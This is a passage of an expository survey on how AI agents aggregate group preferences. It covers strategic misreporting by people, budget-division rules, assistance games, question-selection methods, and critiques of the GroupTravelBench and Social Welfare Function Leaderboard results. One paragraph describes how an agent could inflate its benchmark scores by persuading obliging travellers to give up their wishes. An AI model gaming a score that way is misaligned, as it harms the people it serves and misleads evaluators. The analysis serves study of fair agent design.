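The mechanism has practical problems too. If Ana and Ben agree to overstate the hike's value by one point each, neither pays anything. If money is tight for Cal, a point is worth less money to Cal than to the others, so Cal has less influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that payments are often impractical. Laboratory experiments cited in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) have found that people don't always tell the truth even when it is their best strategy.

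### Dividing a common budget

Dividing a budget gives the agent more freedom than choosing a single plan, because it can spend something on everybody's wishes. Suppose each person lists the projects they approve, and their utility is the share of the budget spent on those projects. Three modest requirements are that no other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off, that nobody gains by submitting a false list, and that everyone gets at least some money for a project they approve. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) shows that no rule meets all three when there are at least six people and at least four projects.

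A much shorter proof works for five people if the rule also treats all people alike and all projects alike. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and two more friends approve these activities:

- Ana: climbing and a concert
- Ben: climbing and dancing
- Cal: boating and a concert
- Dee: climbing
- Eve: climbing and boating

Swapping "boating" and "concert" throughout produces the same five lists in a different order, so the two activities must get equal amounts. Cal approves nothing else, so both must get some money, even though Eve doesn't want the concert.

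Suppose Eve claims to like boating and dancing. This time "concert" and "dancing" are interchangeable and must get equal amounts. But if both got money, the agent could move the concert money to climbing and the dancing money to boating. According to the lists, this would help Dee and hurt nobody. The agent must therefore spend everything on climbing and boating, which is what Eve really wants.

With honest lists, Nash welfare puts 74% of the budget into climbing and 13% each into boating and the concert, so 87% goes to activities Eve likes. If Eve lies, the split becomes 60% climbing and 40% boating. Her share rises to 100%, and Ana's drops from 87% to 60%.

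If Eve really did prefer boating and dancing, three well-known rules would divide the budget as follows:

| Rule | Climbing | Boating | Concert | Dancing | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | something for everyone |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | no dominated result |
| Nash welfare | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | no gain from lying |

Maximizing the sum gives people no reason to lie here, because they can only approve or disapprove of a project and so can't exaggerate. The conditional utilitarian rule divides the budget equally among the people and spends each person's share on whichever of their approved projects has the most support. This wastes a little money, since a 70–30 split between climbing and boating would give Dee more and nobody less. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues found that the waste is small when the group is small,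 so the rule suits friends sharing a budget.

An agent could also accept some lying if people have little to gain from it. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove that under Nash welfare no lie can more than double a person's utility. They also show that any rule with as strong a guarantee for like-minded groups as Nash welfare must let some people nearly double their utility by lying. Under leximin, the largest possible gain grows with the number of projects.

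Their simulations with 100 voters and ten projects suggest that typical gains are much smaller. In every simulated vote under Nash welfare, somebody could gain by lying, but the best lie raised that person's utility by only 11–18% on average. The figure was 73–74% under leximin, where people could leave out projects that would be funded anyway and list only those that would otherwise get nothing. These figures are for the person with the most to gain, who knows everyone else's ballot, so most people would gain less.

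The limit of two also holds for richer preferences, as long as the group can divide or randomise. Suppose the friends can draw lots between weekends. If Cal tells the crude lie under the product and rates the cabin 1, Nash welfare mixes the hike and the city trip, and Cal's true expected utility falls from 4 to about 3.2. A more careful lie of (0, 2.5, 5) raises it from 4 to only about 4.3.

### Learning from what people do

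An agent can also learn from people's actions, and people may have to act against their own interests to mislead it. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing at first what that person wants. With one person, as in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person and the robot share a goal, and the difficulty is communication. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and maximises the sum of their utilities. Each person cares only about their own utility, so they have a reason to mislead the robot.

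People can lie through actions as well as words. Suppose a robot watches how many hours two people spend hiking, then plans a hike of the average length for both. If one person hikes for two hours, the other, who wants six, can hike for ten to bring the average to six. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper with the same main title, give a fast method for finding such misleading behaviour when a robot matches the average features of what people do, so the robot can't count on manipulation being too hard to work out.

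But ten hours of hiking is unpleasant for someone who wanted six. The earlier paper uses this discomfort in a "bandit" version of the game, named after slot machines with several arms. People repeatedly choose from a fixed set of options and receive the resulting utility. The robot sees what they choose, but not how much they enjoy it, and then chooses for the group.

For the friends, this could mean that each decides T trial weekends. The agent records each person's most frequent choice as a vote, then picks the plan with the most votes for one final weekend. To change the recorded vote, Cal must give up the city trip in at least half of the trials. Cal's next-best plan is worth one point less, so Cal loses at least T/2 points by lying. The final weekend can't be worth more than 5 points to Cal, so with more than ten trials Cal can't gain by lying, whatever the others do. The same calculation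 gives ten trials for Ana and nine for Ben. The friends would need 33 trial weekends to choose the plan for one final weekend.

Even then, the agent would learn only their favourites. None of them would choose the cabin, so the agent would have no evidence that it is a good compromise. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues respond by letting a choice take effect only the first time a person makes it. Because people prefer good outcomes sooner, they reveal their options in order from best to worst. The agent then draws a plan at random, favouring those near the top of people's lists. On the friends' rankings, this would pick the cabin about 30% of the time, less often than either of the other plans.

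The later paper gives a general condition for honesty, which it calls "collegial". Each person maximises

β × (utility from their own actions) + (utility from the robot's plan),

where β measures how much their own actions matter. For a single choice with whole-number utilities no higher than M, pretending costs at least β and can gain at most M. If β is greater than M, honesty is therefore a dominant strategy under any rule the robot might use. If the gap between somebody's best option and the next can be as small as γ, β must exceed M/γ.

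This condition is very restrictive. With whole-number ratings up to 10, each friend's own choices must matter more than ten times as much as the group's plan. If Ana could rate two weekends 10 and 9.9, the factor would rise to 100. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the agent's decision matters little. An agent that watches people spend their own time and money all year, then plans one minor outing, might qualify, but one that plans the group's main holiday wouldn't.

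Smaller consequences still discourage lying. Suppose three people vote on three plans, and each person's utilities for the plans add up to 1. If the other two vote for different plans, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 does better by voting for their second choice, which then wins and gives them 0.4. But if voters also receive the plan they vote for, with β equal to 1, honesty gives 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The paper finds that these consequences reduce the share of possible utilities for which lying can be worthwhile from a third to a ninth.

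Consequences encourage truthful reporting only if they come from the choice itself. Pranksters taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. But people also hide harmless tastes from their employers, so an agent that learned from those accounts would still get a distorted picture of their preferences.

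### Whom to ask when questions are limited

Even honest people may leave gaps in the agent's information, because few want to answer a long list of questions. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao, Zollo et al., 2026) describes a system that chooses which questions to ask and whom to ask. It uses a language model to estimate how informative each question would be, and fills in missing answers from those of similar people. Because it aims to learn about the group as a whole, its estimates for some members could still be poor.

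Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) address that problem in a later paper, *Who Should We Listen to More?* In their model, each person has a list of comparisons between two AI responses. A base model predicts which response the person would prefer, and the agent can replace a limited number of predictions with the person's real answers. Each person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the remaining predictions. Utility here measures how accurately the training data represent a person, not how satisfied that person is.

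The agent combines these utilities using a version of alpha fairness with ρ = 1 − a. A ρ of 1 gives the sum of the utilities, and lower values favour people whom the data represent badly. The designers can also give a target group extra weight. In this method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), the agent repeatedly asks the question that would raise the welfare score most.

To estimate what a question is worth, WAPA compares the base model's prediction p with the average prediction μ of several other models:

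expected error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

Suppose the base model gives a 90% probability that Cal prefers the hike to the cabin, but the other models average 50%. The expected error is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if every model, including the base model, gives 50%. WAPA would therefore check the 90% prediction first, whereas a method that asks where the base model is least certain would start with the 50% prediction.

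WAPA then multiplies this value by a factor that depends on how well the data already represent the person. In the main fairness setting (ρ = −5), a question to someone with a utility of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as an equally informative question to someone with a utility of 0.9.

Ding and colleagues prove that choosing one question at a time in this way gives the highest estimated welfare possible for the budget. Each answer removes a fixed amount of a person's estimated error, and further gains for the same person never become more valuable, so the agent has no reason to save questions for later. The proof doesn't require the other models to be right, so if they share the base model's mistakes, WAPA will maximise an inaccurate estimate of welfare.

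The main experiments used simulated people from four world regions, with synthetic preferences. Each method could ask about 20% of the comparisons. These are the results for Africa, in per cent:

| Method | Average utility | Worst-represented 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Least certain predictions | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
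| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, target weight doubled, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Choosing better questions helped the worst-represented people far more than changing the welfare formula did. With equal weights, lowering the formula's ρ from 1 to −5 raised their utility by at most 0.3 points in any region. Giving the target group extra weight had a much larger effect, partly at the expense of badly represented people outside that group.

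Ding and colleagues then trained models on the resulting data. With real answers to a fifth of the comparisons, WAPA achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that real answers to all of them would have brought. The choice of priorities had almost no effect at this stage, as varying the weights and ρ in two regions changed no measure of utility for the people in the training data by more than 0.13 points. Thirteen human raters also ranked written responses for how well they suited the simulated people. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, against 2.75 for random questions and 2.31 for a model trained on all the real answers, although the model trained on all the real answers ranked first more often.

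An agent choosing one shared plan needs a different measure of a question's value, because a more accurate rating is useful only if it could change the plan. Suppose the weekend ratings are the agent's guesses, and it can check only one. Under the sum, it should ask Cal about the cabin, since any answer above 5 would make the cabin beat the hike. Asking anyone about the city trip would be pointless, because even a 10 would only tie it with the hike. Under maximin, the agent could usefully ask Ana or Ben about the city trip, because an answer below 4 would switch the plan to the cabin. Asking either of them about the hike wouldn't help, because no answer could change the plan while Cal's rating for it stays at 1. So the agent has to know which rule it will apply before it can decide whom to ask.

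## How good and how fair are the plans of current AI agents?

In GroupTravelBench, a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, an agent must join a group chat, find out what two to six travellers want, settle their conflicts and write an itinerary. The 650 trips all take place in China, last two to seven days and cover one to three cities. Nearly a third are for six people.

### A group chat with hidden preferences

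Other language models play the travellers. Each has a private list of about 23 preferences, which Cheng and colleagues generated from the profiles of real users and from real attractions, restaurants and fares. Preferences come in four strengths:

| Strength | Example | Plan includes it | Plan leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must | insists on one famous palace | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | would like some museums | +1 | 0 |
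| Avoid | would rather skip theme parks | −1 | 0 |
| Reject | refuses to eat hotpot | −2 | 0 |

Exceeding someone's budget or their limit on daily activity also costs two points.

The agent starts with only the cities, the dates, the type of group and the few wishes that the travellers mention in their opening messages. It has to infer how strong a preference is from how firmly a traveller states it. In 503 of the 650 trips, at least one traveller wants something that another wants to avoid.

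When the agent notices such a conflict, it can choose a side, ask one traveller to give something up, or split the group for a sight or a meal. Everybody must share hotels and the journeys between cities. Cheng and colleagues decided beforehand which travellers would agree to give something up, and nobody agrees more than twice. After a traveller agrees, the program rewrites that person's preferences and scores the plan against the new list. The chat ends as soon as the agent produces a plan, so nobody can object to it.

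Let uᵢ be traveller i's points, N the number of travellers and K the number of subgroups in each split. Then

group utility = [sum of all uᵢ − sum of (K − 1) over all splits] / N.

Group fairness is, as before, the lowest uᵢ as a percentage of the highest.

If three travellers split into two subgroups for one afternoon and finish with 8, 6 and 4 points, group utility is (18 − 1)/3, or about 5.7, and group fairness is 50%. The 1-point penalty for splitting doesn't affect the fairness score.

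### What the agents achieved

Each model planned every trip three times.

| Model | Group utility | Preferences found | Group fairness | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 64% | 54.2% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 31% | 52.1% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 30% | 44.9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 7.35 | 26% | 49.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 31% | 48.1% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.97 | 21% | 41.9% | 1% |
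| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 6.20 | 18% | 48.6% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 6.12 | 18% | 41.7% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 5.72 | 22% | 47.6% | 0% |

Seven of the nine models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so this is largely a test of one model family. Newer models now exist and may well do better.

The finding that agents ask too few questions is well supported. Cheng and colleagues allowed 15 to 25 rounds of conversation, depending on the difficulty of the trip. GPT-5.1 used 8.9 on average and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 7.3, so both usually stopped well before the limit, even though the travellers would have answered more questions. DeepSeek's lead may be partly due to the simulated travellers running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, since questioning a model from the same family may be easier.

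A good plan takes more than finding the travellers' preferences. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max both found 31% of them, but Qwen's plans were worth a third more to the average traveller. GPT-5.1 did much better at handling conflicts, which the language model judging the conversations rated almost as highly as DeepSeek's. An agent can evidently sound like a good mediator and still plan a mediocre trip.

Very few plans were valid, but most of the errors were missing entries for local transport, such as a taxi from a museum to lunch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about 42,000 of these errors in 1,950 runs, or more than 20 per run. Visits outside opening hours and overlapping activities were far rarer. A single error makes the whole plan invalid, even though travellers can easily find their own taxi but can do nothing about a closed museum. The low rate of valid plans therefore shows that these agents can't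 reliably write a complete schedule, not that nine trips in ten would fail in practice.

Agents also rarely settled conflicts by agreement. On average across four models, about 67% of trips ended without an accepted compromise. The 22.6% of trips without a conflict didn't need one, but even if all of them are among the 67%, agents obtained no compromise in at least 57% of the trips with a conflict. Cheng and colleagues blame weak negotiating skills and incomplete knowledge, since an agent can't mediate a conflict it hasn't discovered. Both explanations are plausible. However, these percentages count only accepted compromises, and some travellers were told to refuse, so agents asked for compromises more often than the percentages suggest.

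### What the fairness score rewards

Cheng and colleagues conclude from fairness scores below 55% that none of the models can distribute utility equitably. This is the weakest of their main conclusions, more because of the score and the instructions than because of the models.

As with the damp campsite, levelling down raises the ratio. A group can also score lower just because one member has a shorter list. Suppose Ana's wishes for a trip are worth 12 points, Ben's 10 and Cal's only 4. A plan that grants every wish scores 33%, while a dominated plan with utilities of (4, 4, 4) scores 100%.

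The scoring of dislikes makes this worse, because a plan earns no points for respecting what somebody wants to avoid. If Cal's only requests are no temples and no spicy food, and the agent honours both, Cal gets 0 points and the group's fairness is 0%. The simulated travellers typically had wishes as well as dislikes, so few cases will be this extreme. But anyone who mainly wants to avoid things will lower the score even when the agent does exactly what they asked.

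A better measure would rescale each person's points so that 0% is the worst total their own list allows and 100% is the best, then take the lowest score in the group. Cal would score 100% in both examples when the agent grants every request. Relative utilitarianism uses the same 0-to-1 scaling, which has the same drawbacks here.

The ratio is also unreliable when utilities are negative. Two travellers with −2 points each get a fairness score of 100%. If one has −1 and the other −4, the score is 400%, four times as high for a worse and less equal result. If the highest utility is 0, the formula divides by zero. Cheng and colleagues give no rule for any of these cases. Negative totals are probably uncommon, since group averages are between about 6 and 10 points, but a traveller who is over budget, exhausted and taken to a temple against their wishes could easily have one.

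Some models also failed to produce a plan in some runs. Qwen3.5-Plus failed in 27% of its runs, often because it kept repeating the same search. If the averages count a missing plan as zero, its fairness in the trips it finished was about 61%, well above DeepSeek's 54%. The models' fairness ranking may therefore depend partly on how the program treats missing plans.

An agent could also improve both scores by persuading the most obliging traveller to give up their wishes. If Ben insists on flying and Cal insists on the train, the agent can ask Cal to fly. When Cal agrees, the program can replace "train" with "flight" on Cal's list, and the flight then earns Cal two points, as if Cal had wanted it all along. The limit of two compromises per person restricts this, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which obtained the most compromises, averaged only 0.65 per trip. The problem would matter more for an agent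 that was better at persuasion.

The agents were told to maximise the total points across all travellers, not to aim for a high fairness score. Their instructions did open with a general wish for a plan that "satisfies everyone as much as possible", but an agent that gave up group utility to help the worst-off person would have been disobeying the instruction to maximise the total, which came after an explanation of the points. The scores therefore show how agents perform when they try to maximise the sum, not what they could do if someone asked for an equal plan.

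No one can calculate the price of fairness from these results either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible itineraries to find the one with the highest group utility. Without knowing that maximum, we can't tell whether DeepSeek's 10.47 points are close to it, or how many points a fairer plan would lose. If an agent plans badly, a different plan may make everyone better off.

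### Larger groups and the "vocal majority"

Group fairness fell from about 75% for two travellers to about 35% for six, while group utility rose. Cheng and colleagues think this shows that coordination becomes disproportionately harder as groups grow. They add that models increase group utility by satisfying "the vocal majority" but fail to distribute it across the group.

Some of the fall in fairness would occur even if the process treated everybody identically. Suppose each traveller's utility is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some maximum. Once we know the highest of the n numbers, the other n − 1 are spread evenly between 0 and that number, so the lowest is on average 1/n of the highest. Expected fairness is therefore 50% for two people and 17% for six.

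Real plans are less erratic than that. If utilities are instead spread evenly between 3.8 and 10 points, fairness averages 75% for groups of two, as in the benchmark, and about 52% for groups of six. On this rough model, group size alone explains 23 of the 40 percentage points by which fairness fell.

The other 17 points may reflect the difficulty of coordinating six people, but the trips also differed in other ways. Most of the two-person trips were in the easiest category, and none of the six-person trips were. Couples and families were designed to share many tastes, while the larger groups included six college roommates with more independent wishes. Isolating the effect of group size would require keeping the trip fixed and adding travellers one at a time.

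The rise in group utility is also weak evidence about majorities. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to longer trips through more cities, which have more time slots for earning points.

The fairness score can't show whether most travellers did well or badly, because it uses only the utilities of the best-off and worst-off. Utilities of (10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 3.5) and (10, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) both give 35%, although the agent neglected one person in the first group and favoured one in the second.

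Given their instructions, these agents are still likely to favour majorities. A museum that four travellers insist on is worth eight points, and one that two insist on is worth four. To get the highest total, an agent with time for only one museum should choose the first, even if the four travellers spoke quietly.

The word "vocal" also implies that people get more by talking more or pressing harder. Yang and colleagues likewise worried that models would favour whoever words a request most assertively. Testing this would require keeping the travellers' preferences fixed while varying how often or how firmly they state them. In GroupTravelBench, however, firmness is tied to the points at stake, so an agent that gives way to the firmest speaker may just be responding correctly to the scoring system. The "vocal majority" hypothesis is reasonable, but these results don't test it.

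### Twenty mayors and some simple rules

GroupTravelBench also has no simple rule to compare the agents with. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) included such rules in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, which tested 20 language models on a different task, and the comparison changes how well the models appear to perform.

Each model plays the mayor of a small town whose 12 workers are smaller language models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The mayor assigns each task to one worker. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. The worker earns a commission whether or not the answer is right. If it is wrong, the mayor can give the task to another worker.

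Shi and colleagues grouped the tasks into 63 series of 50 so that the same workers tend to do well throughout a series. A mayor therefore can't achieve both high output and equal shares just by matching workers to their specialities. After every assignment, the mayor sees each worker's record, the overall return so far and the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each worker has received.

The final score is

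(1 − Gini) × return,

where the return is the number of solved tasks divided by the computing time the workers used. The mayors never see this formula. Their instructions ask them to allocate work "fairly and efficiently".

| Mayor | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: workers with the highest return so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
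| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (lowest model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: one of the six highest returns so far | 0.53 | 34.3 | 17.0 |

The scores differ slightly from the products of the other two columns, presumably because Shi and colleagues calculated a score for each series and then averaged the scores.

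Two rules beat all 20 models. One picks the worker who has had the fewest tasks and breaks ties by best return. The other, the greedy rule, picks from the workers with the highest return so far. Random choice beats 15 of the models. Shi and colleagues chose a product as the score so that a mayor couldn't do well by sacrificing one aim entirely to the other, and they credit the best models with striking a balance. But the two rules that beat every model are the ones that most directly pursue a single aim.

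The models include versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. They date from March to September 2025, and newer ones now exist. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) revised *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* in July, but the new version still covers 20 models and reaches the same main conclusions.

Several models near the top of a popular chat leaderboard finished near the bottom of this one. This doesn't show that skill at allocation has little to do with general ability, because the models weren't told how to weigh the two aims. A model acting as mayor would lose points for a difference of opinion if it gave equality more or less weight than the scoring formula does.

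### Are the models utilitarian?

Shi and colleagues' other main conclusion is that most models have a strong "utilitarian orientation", meaning that they put the group's productivity above equality. Some evidence supports this. Every model distributed work less equally than random choice did, despite an instruction to be fair and a running report of the Gini coefficient. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), a separate study of how models divide resources, also found that they rarely chose the most equal allocation.

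But a mayor who cared mainly about productivity should have achieved a high return. The greedy rule's return was 122, while the highest of any model was 69. GPT-5 gave up nearly as much equality as the greedy rule but got about a third of its return.

Suppose a mayor picks 28 of the 63 series at random and uses the greedy rule for those, and in the other 35 serves whoever has had the fewest tasks. The expected averages are 0.64 for equality and 76 for return. Every model scored lower on both measures, so favoring productivity over equality doesn't explain the models' low equality.

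A better explanation is that many mayors chose the wrong workers. At the start, each mayor sees the workers' scores on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge but not their speed, which strongly affects the return. For example, a worker who solves a fifth of the tasks in a tenth of a second each has a higher return than one who solves four fifths in two seconds each. A mayor who wants every problem solved might sensibly choose the second worker and would look inefficient.

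The models that did badly tended to assign tasks according to the workers' initial test scores. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.88 with the worker's initial score but only 0.26 with the worker's actual return, and Grok 4's overall return was barely better than random. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Shi and colleagues call this reliance on initial labels "profile bias", and it explains the low returns much better than utilitarianism does.

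Some of the feedback may also have been wrong. In the sample that Shi and colleagues print, one worker has solved one of two tasks but is listed with a reward of zero and a "low" return. Judging by the costs shown, this worker had the best return in the town. If entries like this were common during the tests, a mayor who trusted the feedback would have passed over productive workers.

The label "utilitarian" is doubtful for a more basic reason. This benchmark measures a worker's welfare by the number of tasks they receive, since each task brings a commission. Group utility, the sum of the workers' utilities, is therefore the total number of assignments. Giving all the work to the best people doesn't raise this total and may lower it, because a failed task is assigned again and brings another commission. And if an extra commission matters less to somebody who already has many, a utilitarian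 mayor should share the work evenly, as the fewest-tasks rule does. The value of the solved problems could be added to the total, but the mayor's instructions contain nothing about who benefits from them. The benchmark therefore measures a conflict between output and equality rather than between group utility and fairness.

### What a sentence in the prompt changes

Shi and colleagues report that the models become more utilitarian when they write less before choosing. The detailed results show less equality but no gain in average return. (One column seems to be mislabelled as the score, since its values match the Gini coefficient.) When nine models had to explain each choice in a single short sentence, average equality fell from about 0.48 to 0.41. Average return fell slightly, from 55.1 to 54.3, with increases for five models and decreases for four. Hunyuan-TurboS's outcomes became much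 less equal, and its return still fell from 69 to 47.

Appeals to fairness had a clearer effect. Shi and colleagues took ten models, the five with the highest scores and the five with the lowest, and added one of four short passages to the instructions. These are the average changes:

| Addition | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be fair or risk dismissal | +0.08 | −6.3 | +1.5 |
| Be fair and strengthen your position | +0.08 | −7.3 | +1.4 |
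| Appeals to justice or shared values | +0.02 to +0.03 | −1.0 to −2.7 | +0.5 to +0.6 |

Shi and colleagues infer that models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. That may be true, but the threat and the promise also included a direct order, "You must be fair", which the moral appeals did not. The order could account for the whole difference. A fifth version with the order but no consequences would have settled the question.

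Under the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's equality rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its return fell from 72 to 53. That rise is as large as the gap between the most and least equal of the 20 models under the standard instructions. Whatever the explanation, a group that cares how its agent treats the worst-off person will probably achieve more by writing that into the instructions than by looking for a fairer model.

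## Who should choose the aggregation rule?

If one sentence in the instructions can change how an agent treats the worst-off person, whoever writes that sentence has power over the group. That could be the developer, the person who types the request, the whole group or the agent itself. The choice of who decides matters because the evidence suggests that people differ on which rule seems natural.

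### What people choose for others

Masthoff gave 39 computing students three viewers' ratings of ten television clips, including the one that two viewers rated 10 and the third, Adam, rated 1. The students chose which clips the three should watch together if there was time for one, two, and so on up to seven.

Seven students followed the sum exactly. Five followed maximin, and six more did so until their last choice. Another five excluded every clip that anyone rated below some threshold, then chose the clips with the highest averages. These counts make the students look more divided than they were, because the sum and maximin can agree on the first five clips. Almost everyone started with a clip rated 9, 9 and 8, and several students who followed no clear rule still left out the two clips that Adam liked least.

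Ten students preferred a dominated clip to the one that dominated it at least once. Eight of them put a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 ahead of one rated 6, 9 and 7, and two of those eight said they were looking at the gaps between the ratings. Some people evidently level down when they plan for others, so an agent that learned its rule by imitating people might do the same.

In a second experiment, Masthoff asked 22 university staff to imagine being one of the viewers and to judge how satisfied all three would be with sequences that various rules had produced. As in the first experiment, nobody watched the clips. The staff thought the sequences from five of the rules would satisfy all three viewers. They also cared more than Masthoff had expected about each viewer seeing their favourite clip, even if it made somebody else miserable. Such misery is easier to accept for a short clip than for a whole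 weekend.

### How fair a rule looks from outside

Larger surveys have asked people to judge a rule by its results. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026) drew on one that Barile ran with other colleagues. Its 288 participants read about groups of five friends who had rated ten restaurants and already visited three of them. Each participant saw the next recommendation for four groups, all produced by the same rule. They rated from −3 to 3 whether each recommendation was fair, whether it would satisfy the group and whether the members would agree to it.

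The ratings depended heavily on the kind of group. "Most pleasure", which picks the option with the single highest rating, did well when all five friends had similar tastes and badly when one differed from the rest. When the group had two camps, people liked the results of letting members choose in turn. When everyone's tastes differed, the sum did best.

Judgments of maximin were less consistent. In an earlier survey by Barile and colleagues, 399 people judged a recommendation for four friends choosing among three restaurants and thought maximin fairer than two majority-based rules. The 288 people in the later survey thought it less fair than taking turns. A separate study had used the same scenario as the earlier survey but let each participant compare several rules, and maximin did worse than the sum. Seeing the alternatives can apparently make a result look less fair.

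The stakes matter as well. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that people prefer different rules for choosing cars or apartments than for choosing restaurants or films.

All these participants were judging other people's outcomes. In 2017 Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal studied groups that had to divide things among their own members. In their first study, about a third of participants thought the division made by a provably fair algorithm was less than fair. In the second study, people rated such divisions less fair than ones groups had reached by discussion. A mathematical guarantee of fairness therefore cannot replace the group's own agreement.

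### Can a language model apply the rule it is given?

Once somebody has chosen a rule, the agent has to apply it. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested four small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on 1,000 invented groups. The groups had two, four or eight members and 5 to 50 options. For each group, the models had to pick the winning option under one of four rules described in the prompt.

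The best model, Phi4, was right 83% of the time, and the weakest two 56%. Maximin was the hardest rule, with an average accuracy of 58%. Phi4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings but many with 100 or more, and the layout of the ratings made a large difference:

| Ratings in the prompt | Phi4, ratings listed by option | Phi4, ratings listed by person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% |
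| 400 | 40% | 16% |

A group chat produces something like the second layout, since each person states their own wishes. Three worked examples in the prompt raised Phi4's accuracy on these large groups from 57% to 85%. But a few lines of code would apply any of the four rules without error, so an agent that can run code should apply the rule that way.

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) told three newer models to apply the sum or maximin to two people's ratings of five options, and they were right in all 1,500 trials. Phi4 was also nearly perfect on problems of that size, so this result doesn't show how the newer models would handle 400 ratings.

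It's harder to tell which rule a model used when nobody named one. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four small models the ratings of 1,500 random groups of four and asked for a top-ten list with an explanation. They compared each list with the lists that four rules would produce, using a score where 1 is a perfect match.

Three of the models usually produced lists closest to those obtained by summing the ratings. Gemma's lists were closer to those from the "most pleasure" rule when there were 25 or 50 options, yet 74% to 84% of its explanations referred to averaging. With 25 options, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it. With 75 options, 64% of Mistral's explanations mentioned diversity, but the items were anonymous and their ratings random, so it's unclear what diversity referred to.

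The comparison is rough, because different rules often favour the same items. With 25 options, Llama's lists scored 0.92 against the sum but also 0.82 against maximin, and random lists scored 0.67. Still, such an explanation is not a reliable way to check whether an agent treated the group fairly, and running the stated rule on the ratings is much better.

### Letting a model pick the rule for each group

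Since people prefer different rules for different groups, an agent could choose the rule to suit the group. The system in *Consensus vs. Dissent* generates a recommendation from each of six rules, then uses a language model to predict how people would rate each one. Waterschoot and colleagues trained the model on 890 of the judgements from the survey of 288 people, along with reasons a larger model wrote for those judgements. The model scores each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and agreement, and the system presents the one with the highest average.

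They tested it on 284 new people, about 40 for each rule, using the same −3 to 3 scale:

| Rule | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Taking turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Sum | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Approval voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

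The system had the highest averages for fairness and agreement, but the evidence that it beats the best fixed rules is weak. Across all seven conditions, the rule had a statistically significant overall effect only on agreement. Across all groups, the system clearly beat the majority rule on fairness and the most-pleasure rule on agreement. When the group had two camps, it also beat the sum on both measures. The study reports no significant advantage over taking turns. The test used only 16 groups, and in ten of them the system picked the sum or taking turns, so its recommendation matched that rule's.

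A deeper problem is that the system chooses among six restaurants, not among rules, and then names whichever rule happened to recommend the winner. Using it therefore doesn't commit the agent to maximin or the sum next time. The group has really adopted the rule "do what outsiders would probably call fair", and a member who loses out may not care what outsiders think.

### What models do when nobody settles the question

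Du studied who gets to choose the rule in practice, using 2,000 test cases with two people and five options each. The sum and maximin selected different options in 1,200 cases. Half the cases used random ratings from 0 to 10, and the other half used real film ratings from 0.5 to 5 stars, taken from pairs of people who had rated the same five films.

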